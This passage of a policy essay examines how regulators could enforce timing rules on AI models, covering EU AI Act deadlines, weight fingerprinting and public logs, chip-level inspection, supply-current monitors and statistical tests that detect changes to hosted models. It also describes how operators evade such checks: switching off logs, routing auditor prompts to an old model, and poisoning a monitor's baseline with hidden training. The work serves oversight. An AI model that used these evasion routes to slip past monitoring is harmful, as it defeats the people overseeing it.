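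Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the EU's guidelines never treat the original developer's later changes to a model as a new model. A developer could therefore add a new ability by updating an old model instead of releasing a successor, which is attractive if old models have more time to comply.

### Launches before a legal date

The EU's rules for general-purpose models gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025, when the rules took effect. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission, while newer ones had to comply at once.

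In practice, the reward for launching early was smaller, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. For a company willing to ignore the rules until then, launching early would put off the risk of fines by one year instead of two.

The dates of the major launches give little sign of a rush to beat the deadline. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in late July. But OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5 was the most important of these, and OpenAI could have gained a lot by launching it six days sooner. The model may not have been ready by then, but its launch date is reasonable evidence that the deadline did not determine OpenAI's schedule.

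There are too few launches for counting them to settle the matter. Suppose developers normally launch six important models a month, but one year launch nine in July and three in August. The three extra launches in July match the three missing in August, which gives a displaced share of one. But if launches occurred at random, about 15% of months would have nine or more anyway. Internal schedules would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that a company had moved a launch earlier and cut its tests to do so.

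Claude Opus 4.1 may not have needed an early launch. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, and if the new version used the same pre-training run, it would count as the same model and have until 2027 to comply. In January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

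In July 2025, groups representing large technology firms, including Google's owner Alphabet, Meta and the French developer Mistral, urged the European Commission to delay the AI Act by years, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025). The Commission kept its planned date for the rules on general-purpose models.

Some companies launched models on their own schedule and put off complying with the rules, which require developers to publish a detailed summary of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models after the rules took effect with only brief descriptions of their data. It suggested that they were delaying until enforcement began, and that each was waiting for another to publish first.

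By March 2026 the leading developers still had not published training data summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. Several came from small open-source teams, so a lack of staff can't easily explain the larger companies' delay.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more developers had published summaries around the enforcement date. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the group had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing, not counting models with until 2027 to comply.

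So developers paid more attention to the date when fines became possible than to the date when the duty began. The missing summaries concern openness about data, and companies might take an overdue safety test more seriously. Still, lawmakers who give developers a year without enforcement should expect some of them to use it. Lawmakers could remove the reward for an early launch by setting one compliance date for old and new models. Developers would then have to document old models sooner, which may be difficult if they kept poor records.

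### Continuous monitoring

Zou found no gap at American air-quality sites that measured every day, and measuring one day in three may be enough to remove most of the problem. At sites on that schedule, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou warns that polluters can still exploit it, especially far from a daily monitor. Moving the roughly 600 sites that measured one day in six to daily measurement would have cost about $12 million a year, on top of the $48 million the whole network already cost.

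A hosted AI model is easier to test often, because software can send it the same few hundred prompts every hour without anyone collecting a filter. Such tests might have caught Grok's strange replies before many users noticed them, if some of the prompts had been about unrelated subjects.

But continuous monitoring fails if it measures the wrong thing. Factories in China evaded the monitoring stations, which ran all the time, because the stations measured the river and not the waste leaving each factory. Zhao and Yuan recommend monitoring each factory's discharge pipe, and Agarwal and colleagues found that direct monitoring of polluters prevented the night-time rise. For an AI developer, monitoring a model's public answers is like monitoring the river. Monitoring the pipe would mean recording who changed the model, who used it internally and what they used it for.

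That record also has to keep running. A developer that controls its own log could switch it off before a risky experiment, much as some air monitors stopped recording on days with bad air. Mu and colleagues suggest filling in the missing days with estimates based on nearby monitors, so that a shutdown no longer improves a county's average. A developer's log has no comparable records to estimate from, so an auditor could instead treat each unexplained gap as if it contained the riskiest activity recorded that month, which would give the developer a good reason to avoid gaps.

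### Random checks

Unannounced checks take less work than constant ones and can still catch repeated risky changes. Suppose testers have an independent one-in-six chance of examining a model on any given day, and a developer makes a risky change on five separate days, reversing it each night. The chance of a check on at least one of those days is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. With 12 risky days, it is 89%. If the testers published their calendar, as the EPA did, the developer could avoid every check.

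Random checks are hard for air monitors because field staff have to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. Zou also doubts that local governments could keep secret a schedule drawn up a year in advance. Testers of a hosted model can avoid both problems by using ordinary accounts and choosing the days themselves. Internal deployment is harder to check by surprise because testers have to ask the developer for access, which gives the developer warning.

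A rare, well-publicised inspection can change behaviour only briefly. When China's central government sent inspectors to a region for a month, factories there released much less waste in the rain, but Zhao and Yuan found that the factories returned to their old behaviour within a month of the inspectors leaving. An annual audit of an AI company might have an equally short effect unless the auditors kept access to its logs afterwards.

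### Rules that cover internal use

More frequent testing does not address internal deployment if the rule applies only from public release. A rule could instead start counting time when staff first use a model for substantial work, and require logs and limits from that day. It should treat successive snapshots as one model. Otherwise, each small update would restart the count, or staff could keep working with the version just before the one under review.

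Amodei's proposal already restricts internal use, because it would bar a new model from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days. Staff would probably give that work to the previous model instead, so a large share of it could move. But the moved work may be less dangerous, because the previous model is less capable and developers have had longer to find its faults. If 90% of the work moved to a model that was a third as risky, the rule would still remove 70% of the work's original risk.

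## Whether outsiders can tell when a model was changed

A rule that sets a period starting when staff first use a model, or that forbids changes until 5 January, works only if outsiders can find out when the model was first used or changed. Surprise inspections make evasion harder, but an inspector who arrives on 20 January still has to work out which version the company was running on 20 December. The evidence could come from the developer's own records, records kept by chips, or changes in the model's answers.

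### Fingerprinting the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A developer can publish the code without revealing the weights.

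A developer that had promised a freeze from 10 December to 5 January could make the promise checkable in five steps:

1. On 10 December it calculates the fingerprint of the weights it is serving.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key, so that others can confirm who submitted it.
3. It sends the signed fingerprint to a public log run by someone else, who adds the date and time.
4. The log combines each new entry with a fingerprint of all the earlier ones. Altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of a later one would notice.
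5. During the freeze, an inspector picks machines that are answering customers, calculates the fingerprint of the weights on each, and compares it with the log.

The signature and the log are needed because, as *Modelstamp* (2026) explains, a match shows only that a file corresponds to the recorded fingerprint. Someone who could replace both the file and the fingerprint could still produce a match. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a software-signing system that checks the signer's identity and records signatures in such a log. *Atlas* (2025) extends the record back through a model's history. Each processing or training step gets a signed entry containing the fingerprints of its inputs, so an auditor could trace a fine-tuned model back to its original.

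The fifth step is the hardest, because the developer controls the machines. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which software in a protected part of the machine fingerprints the weights at start-up and issues a statement that others can check remotely. An inspector would still need to know that customers' requests went to that machine.

The time stamp shows that the weights existed by a certain date, but not when the developer made them or began to use them. A developer could wait until November to log a version it made in January, or log one version and serve another. Developers would therefore have to log each time they started or stopped serving a version, and inspectors would have to check that the entries were true.

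The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so it would have matched throughout the Grok incidents of 2025 and the Claude Code problems of 2026. It would also match if a company logged two approved models and quietly sent more requests to the cheaper one. But storing the same weights at lower numerical precision changes the fingerprint completely, even if the answers hardly change.

Developers could close much of this gap by also fingerprinting the system prompt, routing rules and serving software, and logging each separately. More ambitiously, they could provide a cryptographic proof with every answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input. Such proofs have been too slow for busy services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a system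 that takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Shavit's plan for catching large training runs

A developer that wants to hide a training run will not log it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a three-part plan for governments to find such runs. (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time.)

First, built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally copy whatever part of a model's weights was in the chip's memory. The owner would store the copy, and a fingerprint of the copy would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trusted. The copying would happen at random times so that the owner could not swap in permitted weights just beforehand.

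Second, the owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors found a fingerprint on a chip, the owner would have to hand over the transcript of the run that led to it. Inspectors would then test whether that run would have produced those weights. Third, governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret stock.

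Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Say that 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips spend 30 days on a forbidden run, and that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. About 95% of those 1,000 chips will have saved at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence. The number of chips that gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding some is:

log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 241

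Repeating this every 30 days would mean inspecting about 2,900 chips a year. Larger runs need more chips and are easier to catch. Shavit gives these figures for an owner of 100,000 chips:

| Operations used in the run | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 10²⁵ | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, would be enough to find a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But the number needed rises in proportion to the world's computing capacity. If capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Epoch AI recently estimated, finding a run of the same size would take nearly seven times as many inspectors after two years.

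Shavit's plan suits a pause on large training runs much better than a freeze on changes to models. Shavit says it does not apply to small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models. Many older chips also lack the hardware features the plan needs, and governments may not be able to locate those chips.

### Cost and feasibility since 2023

Later work suggests that checking the transcripts could be the part that takes the most computing time. In *SciCheck* (2026), verifying a training run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as repeating the training, mainly because the method needs a second full training run for comparison. Re-running ten sampled segments took 2% of the retraining time for one type of model and 13% for another. These models had only a few hundred thousand weights. At frontier scale, spot checks might be affordable, but a second full training run would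 not be.

*Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes with less computation. If two parties run the same training program and get different results, a referee finds the first step at which they diverged, then the first operation in that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. However, the method works only if someone else has repeated the training and different chips give exactly the same results.

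Inspectors could also attach sensors to the hardware. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power readings alone put only weak limits on how much hidden computation a machine could have done. The electric current supplied to a chip is a more detailed signal and looks more promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded this current for one chip while it did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and typically raised the alarm within three seconds, which would date a violation precisely.

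The monitor also raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate. A dishonest operator could also make the monitor miss training by training a model while inspectors record the permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings was enough to make the monitor miss a hidden run entirely.

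*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fingerprinting all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes adding fingerprinting devices to existing data centres and repeating some of the work on computers that each side trusts. A developer might still avoid detection by splitting a run across several small sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives as a reason small data centres may be hard to exempt.

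Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three are technical, and the others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until research advances substantially, but say the human layers need little preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. For the next few years, employees who report secret training runs may provide better evidence than chip-based monitoring.

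### Comparing answers from two dates

Anyone with an account can check a hosted model for changes without the developer's help by sending it the same prompts on two dates. A single pair of answers reveals little, because a model's outputs are usually partly random. The tester needs many answers from each date and a statistical test of whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test from 25 prompts that ask a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with about ten answers to each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which they match. It then calculates:

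distance = average match within the first set + average match within the second set − 2 × average match between the sets

If answers match at 30% of positions both within and between the sets, the distance is zero. If they match at only 25% of positions between the sets, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.1. To see whether chance could explain this, the software can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often the groups are at least as far apart. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the test reports a change.

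At that 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as lower numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate to check 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights, so a tester must compare its answers with ones saved earlier.

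Two later methods are much cheaper. One, a 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues, tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to the most likely next tokens, which some services reveal. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed the probabilities.

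In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the text of the answers. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same word every time, but on these prompts it keeps switching between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can make one word slightly more likely, so that the other stops appearing. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 services.

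The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number of false alarms also depends on where the tester sets the threshold, so AUC is not an error rate. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the service must reveal | AUC | Cost per year |
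|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking probabilities, 2025 | Probabilities of likely tokens | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts, 2026 | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first two rows come from the same benchmark of small changes, and the third comes from a later version with more models. In the later version, a variant of Gao and colleagues' test with less randomness scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

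These methods also find changes in commercial services. The 2025 team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which involved open-weight models. Two providers refused to give details and two did not reply. The 2026 team found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days.

An alarm from an outside test doesn't show whether the developer changed the weights, the prompt or the serving software. Outside tests and weight fingerprints are therefore useful together. If the answers change but the weights still match the logged fingerprint, an inspector knows to check the prompt and the serving software.

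A dishonest provider might recognise an auditor's test prompts and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. To make the comparison, the auditor needs its own copy of the model the provider claims to be running. For a closed model, that copy would have to come from the developer.

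### False alarms and missed changes

A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 3.65 false alarms a year (365 × 0.01) for each unchanged model. An agency watching 100 unchanged models would get about one a day. During a 26-day freeze, a developer that kept its promise would have a 23% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. For small changes, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues derive the best result that any test can achieve:

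chance of missing a change = Φ(z − d)

Here z is the alarm threshold and d is how far the change shifts the test's score, both in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table applies the formula to two invented changes, assuming daily tests.

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms per year | Small change missed (d = 3) | Larger change missed (d = 5) |
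|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 54% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 76% | 10% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% more than doubles the share of small changes that a single test misses. The tester can keep that share at 25% by collecting about 57% more answers, because d grows with the square root of the number of answers. At the prices above, this would add only a dollar or two a year to the cost.

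Repeating the test after an alarm is also cheap. If both tests use fresh answers and a 1% threshold, two false alarms in a row will occur about once in 27 years. The pair would miss a small change 44% of the time, compared with 76% for a single test with a 0.01% threshold. A regulator should therefore test again after a first alarm and ask for the logs if the second test confirms it.

The 2025 team could not confirm which changes were real, so it set a very strict threshold, counting a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above the score's recent average. It found 37 suspected changes and probably missed many smaller ones.

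### Version labels and retirement notices

Most customers rely on labels to know which version of a model they are using. OpenAI offers a dated version, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and a general name, gpt-5-mini, which can later point to a newer version. The difference can confuse even professional users. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether shutting down the dated version on 10 December 2026 would also remove the general name.

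OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. A newer version of the page lists a notice date and a shutdown date for each model, such as 2 June and 1 December 2026 for one image model. After the shutdown date, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard service.

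On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, instead redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many weights. The company recorded the change in its public changelog, and the 2026 team's test detected it independently. But customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old model's name while receiving answers from the new one. A shutdown is more disruptive, but customers are much more likely to notice it.

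Nebius, another hosting company, told the 2025 team that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss particular ones. The team detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including a dated version of GPT-4o that it followed from June to December 2025. This is only modest evidence that OpenAI's dated labels are reliable, because the strict threshold could have missed small changes.

Labels would be more useful for enforcing a timing rule if each had a logged fingerprint and providers published the date whenever a general name began to point to a new version. Testers should also save many answers before a model shuts down, because they can't collect more afterwards.

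### Why downloaded weights escape a freeze

None of these methods can enforce a freeze on weights that people have already downloaded. As Shavit notes, people can copy a trained model without being detected. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy during the freeze has no reason to log the new fingerprint, and outsiders can't send test prompts to a machine they don't know about.

Anyone can still use the original fingerprint to check that a download is genuine. A freeze could also bind companies that host open-weight models for the public, because testers can reach their services and inspectors can visit their data centres.
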